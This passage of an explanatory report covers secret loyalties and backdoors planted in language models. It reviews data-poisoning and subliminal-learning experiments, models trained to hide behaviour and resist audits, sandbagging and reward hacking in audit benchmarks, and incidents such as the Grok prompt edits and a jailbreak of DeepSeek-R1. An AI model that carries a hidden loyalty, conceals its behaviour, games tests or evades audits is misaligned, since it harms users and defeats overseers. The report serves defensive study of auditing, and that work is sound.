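*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights each. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the text.

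The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The team taught a model with 8 billion weights to comply with harmful requests when the requests contained a trigger. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Gibberish is about the simplest payload a backdoor can have, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more poisoned documents. They also didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the safety training that companies give their models before release. In a separate test, they trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour.

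In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger fine-tuned three versions of Qwen-2.5, an openly available Chinese model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. Each became loyal to one politician, whom the paper doesn't name. If a user with extreme views wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the model encouraged the user, even towards violence. It refused if the user supported a different politician, and otherwise behaved like an ordinary assistant.

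Training used about 60,000 conversations, and the loyalty then appeared in about 70 per cent of the test conversations that should have triggered it. For comparison, Lamerton and Roger gave the middle-sized model a simple backdoor, in which a fixed phrase triggered a fixed reply. It worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples.

If a loyalty needs that much more data, people who screen the data have more to find. But one comparison isn't enough to show that it does. A large model has already been trained on a lot of text about famous politicians and how partisans behave, so a better-designed attack might need far fewer examples.

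### Screening the data

To test screening, Lamerton and Roger mixed poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in several proportions. They took 100 conversations at random from each mixture and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each was as training data. Their instructions didn't mention loyalties or the politician.

| Share of conversations poisoned | Rated 5 out of 5 | Poisoned | Clean |
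|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The share of top ratings that were correct fell from 71 to 33 per cent. It seems to have fallen because there were fewer and fewer poisoned conversations to find, while the number of false alarms stayed at two, rather than because the screening model got worse. The model also missed many poisoned conversations. A hundred conversations from the first mixture should include about 12 poisoned ones, but only five of them got the top rating.

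These figures roughly imply that a screening model flags 40 per cent of poisoned conversations and 2 per cent of clean ones, though the real rates could be quite different because the figures come from a handful of conversations. At those rates, if one conversation in 10,000 were poisoned, about one in 500 flagged conversations would actually be poisoned. Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation, which is true as long as somebody still reads flagged conversations carefully after hundreds of false alarms.

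The poisoned conversations were also fairly easy to recognise, since they showed an assistant encouraging political violence. An insider who expected someone to screen the data would choose less alarming examples, if those could also plant the loyalty.

### Traits that survive filtering

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model through training data that look harmless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain number and used the rest to fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same original model. The student then chose the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent.

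Worse traits also passed from teacher to student. One teacher had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. Its student gave harmful answers to neutral questions about 10 per cent of the time, roughly ten times as often as comparison models, even though the team had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data. When the teacher instead wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and the team kept only the correct and harmless-looking ones, the rate was about 8 per cent.

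Cloud, Le and colleagues had already reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that language models couldn't reliably detect the traits in the data. The researchers also read many examples themselves and found no sign of the traits.

This method works only if the teacher and student come from the same or closely matched models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o can pass preferences to each other, probably because they share a starting point, but most other pairs can't. Nature Asia notes that the traits were simple, such as a favourite animal or tree, and that researchers don't yet know whether more complex traits can spread this way.

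Even for simple traits, subliminal learning can depend on how a model is fine-tuned. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied small open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. They found that subliminal learning was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. They couldn't check whether this also holds for OpenAI's models, because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

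The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. In one test, a student named the wolf as its favourite animal 50 per cent of the time with the system prompt used in training, and 13 per cent of the time with none. An attacker couldn't rely on such an unstable trait, but an auditor who tested the model without the right system prompt would probably miss it.

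### A preference that spread between different models

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, avoided the need for matching models. Their teacher model was told to feel positively about a target (Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom) and wrote very short answers to ordinary requests, such as converting a temperature. The team deleted answers that mentioned the target or that a judging model rated as even slightly favourable to it. The rest looked like data for teaching a model to be brief.

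They then trained other models on these answers and tried to stop the preference from spreading. The table shows the percentage of 50 questions about its favourites that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered with the target after training on answers from Google's Gemma 3. Models trained on comparable clean data almost never gave the target as an answer.

| Target | Random tenth of the data removed | Filtered by a model that knew the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
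|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64 | 66 | 44 |
| Reagan | 80 | 64 | 60 |
| Stalin | 33 | 22 | 8 |
| United Kingdom | 50 | 56 | 44 |

The filtering model was given the target, the method, the identity of the model that had written the answers, and examples of what to look for. It still flagged at most 5.8 per cent of the poisoned answers for any target, and the filters flagged clean data about as often. The same kind of filter easily caught an older attack that used a made-up word as its trigger.

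Draganov and colleagues tried eleven defences and describe even the best reductions as marginal. That is fair for most of their results, but paraphrasing removed most of the effect for Stalin. On the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrasing cut the figure for Reagan from 78 to 24 per cent. Another defence used a classifier trained on real poisoned answers for the same four targets, which no ordinary defender would have. It completely blocked the preference for Stalin but failed to block the other three.

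The share of poisoned data mattered more here than the number of poisoned answers, the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found for simple backdoors. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 answers worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. A company might therefore weaken such an attack by adding a lot of data from a trusted source. This may not help against every attack. In *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues mention forthcoming research in which dilution strengthened some backdoors.

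A fondness for the United Kingdom is also much weaker than a loyalty to it. The tests showed that GPT-4.1 would name the country as a favourite, but they did not show that it would slant advice or sabotage work to help the British government. Nobody tested whether human reviewers would notice something odd about the data.

### Questioning a loyal model

If screening fails, an auditor can still test the finished model. Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of getting their models to reveal the loyalty:

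- asking about it directly
- writing the first words of the model's answer, for example "My loyalty is to"
- writing the first words of what looks like the model's private notes
- dropping the chat format, so that the model simply continues a piece of text
- letting the model write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own

They repeated this at five levels of knowledge, with 150 replies for each model at each level. The last three columns give the percentage of replies that revealed the loyalty.

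| Level | What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | They can also have secret loyalties | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | What sets off this loyalty, but not whom it serves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Whom it serves, but not what sets it off | 4.7 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| 5 | Both | 4.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 |

At level 4, the individual techniques succeeded between 0 and 17 per cent of the time. Direct questions had the highest success rates overall, at 10 per cent for the smallest and largest models and 17 per cent for the middle one. Kwon and colleagues write in their summary of the study that direct questioning never succeeded, but this is true only of the first three levels.

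Knowing the principal's name helped far more than knowing what triggered the loyalty. This is partly encouraging, because an auditor can list the governments, companies and politicians who might want a loyal model. But the list of possible conditions is much longer. Running 20 automated conversations for every combination of 100 principals and 50 conditions would take 100,000 conversations, not counting any comparison with clean models.

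The auditors also had to deal with false confessions, because models under this kind of pressure often invent a secret loyalty that fits the question. Another model flagged 106 replies across all the models in the study, but the researchers confirmed only 71 after reading them. After this check, the original Qwen models, which had no planted loyalty, scored zero at every level.

### Why clean models are needed for comparison

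Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditing tool. One language model holds long conversations with the suspect model in invented situations, and another scores the transcripts. The scores barely differed between loyal and clean models at levels 1 to 4.

At level 5, Petri's auditing model played a frustrated supporter of the politician, and the researchers read the transcripts themselves. They saw apparently loyal behaviour in 40, 50 and 40 per cent of conversations with the three loyal models, from smallest to largest, but also in 70 per cent of conversations with the smallest clean model, which had no loyalty and apparently just complied with extreme requests. Without this comparison, an auditor could easily have mistaken poor safety training for a loyalty.

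Another useful check is to change the politician named in the prompt. At level 5, the middle-sized model showed apparent loyalty 18 per cent of the time when asked about its real principal, against 4 to 8 per cent for four other politicians. Anyone can run this check without a clean copy of the suspect model, which most auditors don't have.

Detection rates were low partly because the loyalty was well concealed, and partly because it was so narrow that it seldom affected the model's behaviour. It appeared in about 70 per cent of suitable test conversations, but less often when Petri's auditing model improvised similar ones. In three further models, trained on more diluted data, it appeared in only 3 of 60 such conversations. A loyalty this narrow would also miss many real opportunities to act. A more capable attacker could probably make it more reliable, but auditors might then find it more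 often.

All three models were also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and each had the same kind of loyalty. The results therefore provide little evidence about a model that favours its principal in small ways in every conversation.

In the *Phantom Transfer* audits, researchers asked models simple questions about their favourites, and GPT-5 judged whether something was off in the answers. It flagged models with a constant preference for Reagan every time, but it also flagged a clean model 30 per cent of the time. The team then built models that favoured Catholicism only when the user mentioned Reagan, and the same questions were much less effective at detecting them.

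### A benchmark of 56 flawed models

One or two planted flaws can't show which auditing methods work in general, so for *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. They planted 14 kinds of behaviour, each in four models, varying how they trained the models to show the behaviour and not to confess it. One of the 14 was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions.

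The auditor was an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The team told it that the suspect model had a planted behaviour but not which one. It could chat with the suspect model and, in most runs, use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The team ran the audit 16 times for each model and tool.

With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent. It had another model write many varied openings of texts, and the suspect model continued them without the chat format. The same technique without the other model's help made no difference, partly because the auditor left it unused in two-thirds of the runs.

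One planted behaviour resembled a narrow loyalty. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditor rarely discovered this by chatting with the model, because the auditor had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. But when a tool made the model write the user's messages as well, it wrote messages from users who said they worked there. The auditor followed this lead and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

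These success rates somewhat overstate the auditor's ability. Ten guesses are a lot, and a list of ten that includes the right answer doesn't show which one is right. Every model also had something to find, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the auditor would wrongly flag a clean one. On the other hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and newer models might use the tools better.

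### Probes and sleeper agents

The best-known early experiment on hidden behaviour in language models is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared, such as a particular date. The backdoors survived standard safety training. Adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model not to misbehave on them, sometimes taught the model to hide the backdoor better.

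Three months later, MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found a simple way to catch these models. When a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and a high total means that a particular pattern is present. The team built its probe from pairs of opposite answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. They could use it to detect when the model was about to misbehave without knowing the trigger.

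A probe like this measures what the model is doing at that moment, so it has nothing to detect unless someone supplies the trigger. That makes it more useful as an alarm on a model in use than as a test before release. Lamerton and Roger say nobody knows whether such probes work on models trained to evade them. They suggest trying probes on their own loyal models, which would be a good next step.

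### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025 Marks and colleagues organised a blind test with human investigators. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model, knowing only that there was something to find.

Three of the four teams succeeded, and all three could examine the weights and the training data. The fourth could only talk to the model. One useful tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into thousands of features that a person can try to label, such as "flattery" or "computer code". Because the successful teams also had the training data, their success doesn't show that looking inside the model would have been enough.

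In another game the same year, Taylor and colleagues hid models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues report that investigators with only black-box access couldn't reliably pick them out.

### Do internal tools help an automated auditor?

Five white-box tools raised the auditor's average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest AuditBench models, which had learned their behaviour from documents about it. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations, and they lowered success by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. No white-box tool did as well overall as the best black-box tools.

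One of the exceptions was a model that was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user discussed specific legislation. The auditor found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's activations in words. But it did about as well with black-box tools, finding the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

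Sometimes a tool found the right clue but the auditor ignored it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about coding. Other tools misled the auditor. When the team adjusted models' activations to make them more honest, their answers included confessions to faults they didn't have. The auditor followed these false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent.

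Researchers can locate a planted preference quite precisely if they already know what it is. Nief and colleagues switched their fine-tuning add-on off and on at individual words. Leaving it on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt recovered most of the planted preference for cats or eagles, and switching it off only at that word almost eliminated the preference. They could do this only because they knew the preference and had the add-on as a separate piece.

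### Scanning for triggers and comparing versions

A backdoor scanner tries to reconstruct the trigger automatically. Neural Cleanse, a scanner from 2019, works on models that sort images into categories. For each category, it calculates the smallest change that would make the model put every image in that category. If one category needs a much smaller change than the others, the scanner has probably found a backdoor trigger.

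Scanning relies on the trigger always leading to the same result. A model with a broad loyalty has no single trigger and no fixed response, so there may be no shortcut to find. Scanners are better suited to loyalties activated by a password, but a language model can produce far more responses than an image classifier has categories, so a scanner can't try each one.

Comparing two versions of a model may be more promising. Minder and colleagues showed in 2025 that an AI investigator could identify the subject of a model's fine-tuning much better from changes in the model's activations than by questioning the model. A company normally keeps the version from before fine-tuning, which can serve much like a golden reference for a chip. The comparison helps only if the insider acted after the company saved that version, and outside auditors may not have access to it.

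The method also works best when the fine-tuning covers one narrow subject. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unrealistically easy test cases for this reason. An insider working on a company's main training run could mix the poisoned examples with millions of others on many subjects, so the difference between the two versions would mostly reflect ordinary training.

### Would these methods catch a real insider?

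A success on model organisms is only weak evidence that a method would catch a real insider, because the insider can prepare for it. Petri and the AuditBench models and tools are public, so someone planting a loyalty could run the same audits and adjust the model until they revealed nothing. The researchers who built the model organisms made them resist confession but didn't tune them against every tool.

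Many of these methods use one AI model to check another model or its data, and an insider might also tamper with the model doing the checking. Kwon and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Bowers and colleagues on a constitutional classifier, a model that screens another model's conversations for dangerous content. Bowers's team gave the classifier a backdoor using only 32 poisoned examples. It otherwise worked well enough that ordinary attempts to break it would probably not have exposed the change.

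Real insiders also make mistakes. Tan's build scripts contained a useless test with a typo, and his backdoor was discovered because it slowed logins. Lamerton and Roger trained one loyal model more crudely than the others, and in up to 19 per cent of tests it also encouraged extreme supporters of other politicians, mostly politicians who resembled its principal. An auditor would have more chances to notice a loyalty that extended to other people in this way, but probably couldn't identify the principal at once.

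False alarms matter less here than in checks on ordinary software. There are millions of software updates but only a few dozen leading AI models, so a company or government could spend weeks investigating each suspicious result. Even GPT-5's 30 per cent false-alarm rate on a clean model would be tolerable if investigators had a good way to follow up each alarm, but so far they have one mainly when they already suspect a particular principal.

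We probably learn more from failures on model organisms than from successes. If auditors who know what triggers a loyalty can't find it in a small model that two researchers trained, they shouldn't expect the same questions to expose one planted by an intelligence service. But this applies only to narrow loyalties. According to Kwon and colleagues, it is still unclear whether current methods can produce a model that judges for itself when and how to help its principal, so nobody has been able to test whether auditors would catch one.

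## Incidents: unauthorised or undisclosed influence in deployed AI systems

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a deliberately planted secret loyalty in a released frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. This is weak reassurance about narrow loyalties, because auditors seldom find them even in small laboratory models. Broad loyalties may not exist yet. Banerjee and Aarne thought the models they considered lacked the awareness and independence to scheme for an attacker, but that may no longer be true of newer models.

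The documented incidents are cruder. Most of them involve Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network X.

| Incident | Who had access | What changed | Deliberate? | How it came to light | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | An xAI employee, according to xAI | System prompt | Yes, but xAI disowned it | Users found the instruction | Briefly |
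| Grok, May 2025 | Apparently an xAI employee | System prompt | Yes; motive unknown | Users got irrelevant answers | A few hours |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | xAI | No known change | No, according to xAI | Users read the model's visible reasoning | At least several days |
| ByteDance, 2024 | An intern | Code in a training project | Yes, according to ByteDance | Not public | About two months |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | An outsider who posted text online | Possibly training data | Unclear | A jailbreak worked | Unknown |

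### Edits to Grok's system prompt

Whoever runs a chatbot can change its behaviour for all users by editing the system prompt, without changing the model's weights. In February 2025 users found that someone at xAI had edited Grok's system prompt. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the edit briefly stopped Grok from naming Elon Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. The company blamed a former OpenAI employee who it said hadn't fully absorbed xAI's culture.

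This is the closest known incident to a secret loyalty, because somebody made a chatbot protect two named people without telling its users. But the favouritism came from an instruction that xAI could delete, and nobody has shown that the model itself was disposed to protect the two people.

The next change was much easier to notice. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone altered the prompt to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic, according to xAI's statement in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). For a few hours, Grok brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated things, such as a baseball player's statistics. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) credits *New York Times* reporter Aric Toler with documenting this first.

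xAI called the edit unauthorised and said that whoever made it had got around the company's review of prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. It promised extra checks on employees, a monitoring team working around the clock, and publication of Grok's system prompts on GitHub. It didn't say what had happened to the people responsible, Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted.

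Outsiders can't check whether the change was unauthorised. Musk had often raised the same topic, which would fit an employee who wanted to please him, an employee who wanted to embarrass him, or an instruction from above that the company later disowned. xAI presumably has access logs that could settle this, but the public has only the company's summary, as with Juniper's investigation of its 2012 intruders.

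xAI approved other edits to Grok's prompt. In July 2025 the prompt included instructions to assume that media viewpoints were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok then posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed the second instruction, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Within days, the programmer Simon Willison found the removed instruction in the prompt for the next version, Grok 4.

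Musk sometimes announced such interventions. WUSF (2025) recounts that when Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates. *The New York Times* later put 41 political questions to Grok using xAI's prompts from different times. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes a passage reporting that, by 11 July, the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right and about a third to the left. So even an owner with full authority over a product, and no need to hide his changes, had trouble steering it precisely through its prompt.

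### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

Soon after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users noticed that it looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and the Palestinians, 54 of the 64 citations in its response referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

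In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes getting a similar result on his first attempt. He asked which side Grok supported and requested a one-word answer. Grok's displayed reasoning included a search for Musk's posts on the subject, and it answered "Israel". The system prompt that Grok gave him when asked didn't mention Musk. Willison guessed that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, so it looked up Musk's position when asked for its own. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this.

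Grok's response to a small change of wording supports his guess. When he asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom "you" support, Grok ran different searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. A planted loyalty to Musk should have affected both answers. But this was a single comparison, and Grok's behaviour varied from run to run. When another user asked the original question, it searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

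xAI gave much the same explanation as Willison on 15 July. It added a line to the prompt telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI also said it was working on a fix to the underlying model. The extra line could stop the searches, but it couldn't remove the tendency from the weights.

The explanation is plausible. If it is right, Grok 4 had no secret loyalty, because nobody deliberately caused the behaviour. Outsiders can't rule out that something in the training encouraged it, but they could at least see the behaviour, because Grok displayed its searches. If the model had already learned Musk's positions during training, it could have given the same answers without searching.

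### An intern at ByteDance

The best-known allegation that an insider interfered with training concerns ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media claimed that an intern had put malicious code into the company's training system, then attended meetings about the damage while pretending to know nothing. ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training. It said the interference hadn't affected its large models, and called the rumours of 8,000 affected processors and losses of tens of millions of dollars seriously exaggerated (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*).

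The company then sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), it alleges that he tampered with a research project's code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated. No judgment seems to be public, so these are still only ByteDance's claims. The company hasn't publicly explained how it discovered the tampering.

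Even on ByteDance's account, the intern wanted to damage a project, which Banerjee and Aarne call sabotage, not to give a model hidden aims, which they call subversion. They consider sabotage relatively easy to detect, because routine performance tests can show that a model has got worse. A secretly loyal model could do as well on those tests as one without hidden aims. If the allegations are true, the case still shows that an intern had enough access to interfere with training at a major AI company for up to two months.

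### Jailbreak text and DeepSeek-R1

Pliny the Liberator, the pseudonymous researcher behind the DeepSeek incident, had no authority over the model. Pliny publishes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. A prompt that told R1 to research Pliny's work on "liberating" models, and then liberate itself, got past its safeguards.

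In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) argue that R1 learned this from Pliny's GitHub repository, which held jailbreaks for more than 25 models. The prompt worked without an internet connection, so R1 couldn't have fetched the text while answering. They also mention a July 2024 prediction that poisoned text would take about six months to show up in new models.

Banerjee and Aarne treat the case as a successful backdoor and a real-world attack. But they cite the same article, which Pliny co-wrote, so their report doesn't independently confirm it. The article's claim about the training data is based on the model's output, and the article cites no confirmation from DeepSeek. R1 may well have learned from Pliny's repository, since developers commonly train models on public code. It could also have learned about Pliny from other websites, or it might have obeyed any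 prompt of this kind. Putting an invented name in the prompt could test the last possibility, but the article reports no such comparison.

People can easily misread these cases. In a similar episode, Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen chatbot to produce obscene song lyrics, and some observers called it data poisoning. The security researcher Vitaly Simonovich disagreed in The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*. He thought Qwen's search tool had found Pliny's text online and the model had followed it. This is called indirect prompt injection, and it doesn't change the model's weights.

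It is also unclear whether Pliny meant to influence R1's training. The article calls the text malicious but doesn't say that Pliny posted it for this purpose. If the account is right, the case was data poisoning in effect, whatever Pliny intended. It still differs greatly from Tan's work on XZ Utils, where an insider hid the code and kept the key, because Pliny's text was public and anyone who knew the prompt could use it.

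### Cases from 2026

In the most prominent insider case of 2026, US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer in October with hiding a recording device in a conference room, allegedly to capture conversations about the company's technology (Associated Press, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). The allegation concerns stealing information rather than tampering with a model, but it suggests that AI companies have to consider employees who act against them. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) called for tighter controls on what staff can access.

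In August 2026 Grok falsely accused Musk. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) repeats the chatbot's own explanation. That explanation is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model has no reliable record of why it produced an answer and can easily generate a false explanation. Without logs from xAI, nobody can say whether an insider, a user or an ordinary error was responsible.

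*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes reports from the same month that Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked real people and organisations during tests by the AI Security Institute. This behaviour is dangerous, but there is no sign that anybody planted it to serve a principal.

### Why prompt changes are easy to expose

People discovered the Grok incidents much as Freund discovered the backdoor in XZ Utils, by investigating something odd they noticed while using the product. But Freund noticed a side effect of a backdoor that otherwise worked as intended, while Grok's users in May 2025 saw the planted message itself, because it appeared in answers to questions about baseball. If the instruction had affected only questions about South African politics, far fewer people would have noticed anything strange.

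Prompt changes are unusually easy to expose, even when someone words them more carefully. A system prompt is in ordinary language, so anyone who obtains it can read what its author wanted. Users can often obtain it by asking, because the model processes the whole prompt in every conversation, though the copy may contain errors or the prompt may forbid the model to repeat it. An edit also takes effect suddenly while everything else stays the same, which makes it easier to notice than a change to the weights. New weights usually arrive with a new version of the model, when users expect its answers to change.

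Investigators can also test what a prompt does by removing it. *The New York Times* could swap Grok's old prompts in and out and compare the answers. Outsiders can seldom run this test on a change to a model's weights, because they seldom have both versions.

Publishing prompts on GitHub makes such checks easier, but only if the published prompt is the one in use. Tan exploited a similar mismatch in XZ Utils by putting a script in the release archive that wasn't in the repository. Even a complete, accurate prompt wouldn't show what the company had done to the weights. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer described Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suggested that xAI might have used further training or adjusted the probabilities of certain words. An innocent update could also explain the change, and nobody outside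 the company has been able to determine the cause.

DeepSeek-R1 better shows how much work it takes to find an influence in the weights. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test in which researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks, each with 121 variations of details that shouldn't have mattered, such as who the code was for. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Without any added details, 19 per cent of the programs had serious security flaws. This rose to 27.2 per cent when the researchers said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

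That is 68 flawed programs out of 250, compared with about 48. With so many variations, a few gaps this large could arise by chance, so the similar results for other topics sensitive to the Chinese government, such as the Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement, are better evidence than the Tibet figure alone. An AI model graded the code, and its verdicts on which code was vulnerable matched a human's in 91 per cent of a sample of 85 responses.

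Although anyone could download R1's weights, CrowdStrike published this ten months after the model's release and still couldn't establish why the model behaved this way. It thought DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained R1 to write insecure code. Training meant to satisfy Chinese content rules might have given the model negative associations with these groups, which then affected the code it wrote. Anyone who reads an instruction planted in a prompt can see that a person wrote it, but R1's weights contain no such text, so a deliberate attack and an accident of training could look the same from outside.

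The people who could change a model's weights may also outnumber those who train it. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a laboratory demonstration in which small changes to a model implanted a backdoor without retraining. Anyone with permission to alter the finished file might therefore have the opportunity to plant one, even if they never worked on the training data.

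## Which lessons carry over to AI, and where the comparison fails

The lessons of XZ Utils and Juniper about who may change a product apply almost directly to AI companies. The lessons about inspecting a product carry over less well, because a model has no source code that describes its behaviour. When Google (2025) argued that developers should digitally sign their models, it called a model "an uninspectable collection of weights". This is slightly exaggerated, since researchers can learn something by examining weights.

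Most defences against backdoors in software and chips have some counterpart in AI:

| Older defence | AI counterpart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person review | A second person approves changes to data, weights and prompts | AI systems now do most of the work and most of the reviewing |
| Signed release | Signed weights | An insider may act before the signing |
| Reproducible build | Exactly repeatable training | Slow, and so far practical only for small models |
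| Reading the source code | Reading the training data | Far too much to read, and harmful examples can look harmless |
| Golden reference | An earlier version of the model | It may be compromised too, and ordinary training also changes a model |
| Removing dependencies | Restricting what a model can reach and do | Makes the model less useful |
| Restoring an old version | Returning to earlier weights and training again | Expensive, and somebody has to know when the tampering began |

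### Limits on trusted people

Tan gained authority by doing good work, and eventually could publish releases without anyone else's approval. An AI company takes the same risk if it lets a trusted researcher add training data or replace a model's weights without anyone else's approval. Banerjee and Aarne want several people to authorise changes to the training data, the filters that screen it, and the model in use. They also suggest storing data where nobody can overwrite it, and dividing work on the filters between teams so that few insiders know how to get past all of them. They concede that dividing the work makes people less productive and gives more power to the few who know the whole system.

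Unlike XZ Utils, AI companies can pay reviewers, but they have far more to review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude now writes more than 90 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time. AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and people read about 50 of those. Since the monitors flag only one or two records per thousand, people see at most about one record in a million.

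A two-person rule could become a rule that one AI model checks another. Two copies of one compromised model could then approve each other's changes inside a company, just as someone with several accounts can approve their own changes in an open-source project. A model from a different developer would be a more independent reviewer. AI agents also need their own limits, because they have much the same access as employees.

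### When the people in charge want the backdoor

Juniper had approved Dual_EC at a customer's request, so searching its products for unauthorised code in 2008 would not have found it. The leaders of an AI company could likewise approve a hidden loyalty to themselves, or to a government that buys the model. A two-person rule would do little to stop them if the second person works for the first. Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need, and influence internal reviews.

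Auditors therefore have to ask whose interests a change serves, as well as who approved it, and they need to be independent of the approvers. Juniper commissioned the investigation of its own break-in and never published it, and xAI investigated its own prompt changes. Outside auditors of a model would need its weights, training records and access logs, and the right to publish their findings. Government auditors aren't automatically independent. The NSA designed Dual_EC, and another government agency approved it. A government that wanted a model to be loyal to it would likewise be a poor choice to certify that the model had no such loyalty.

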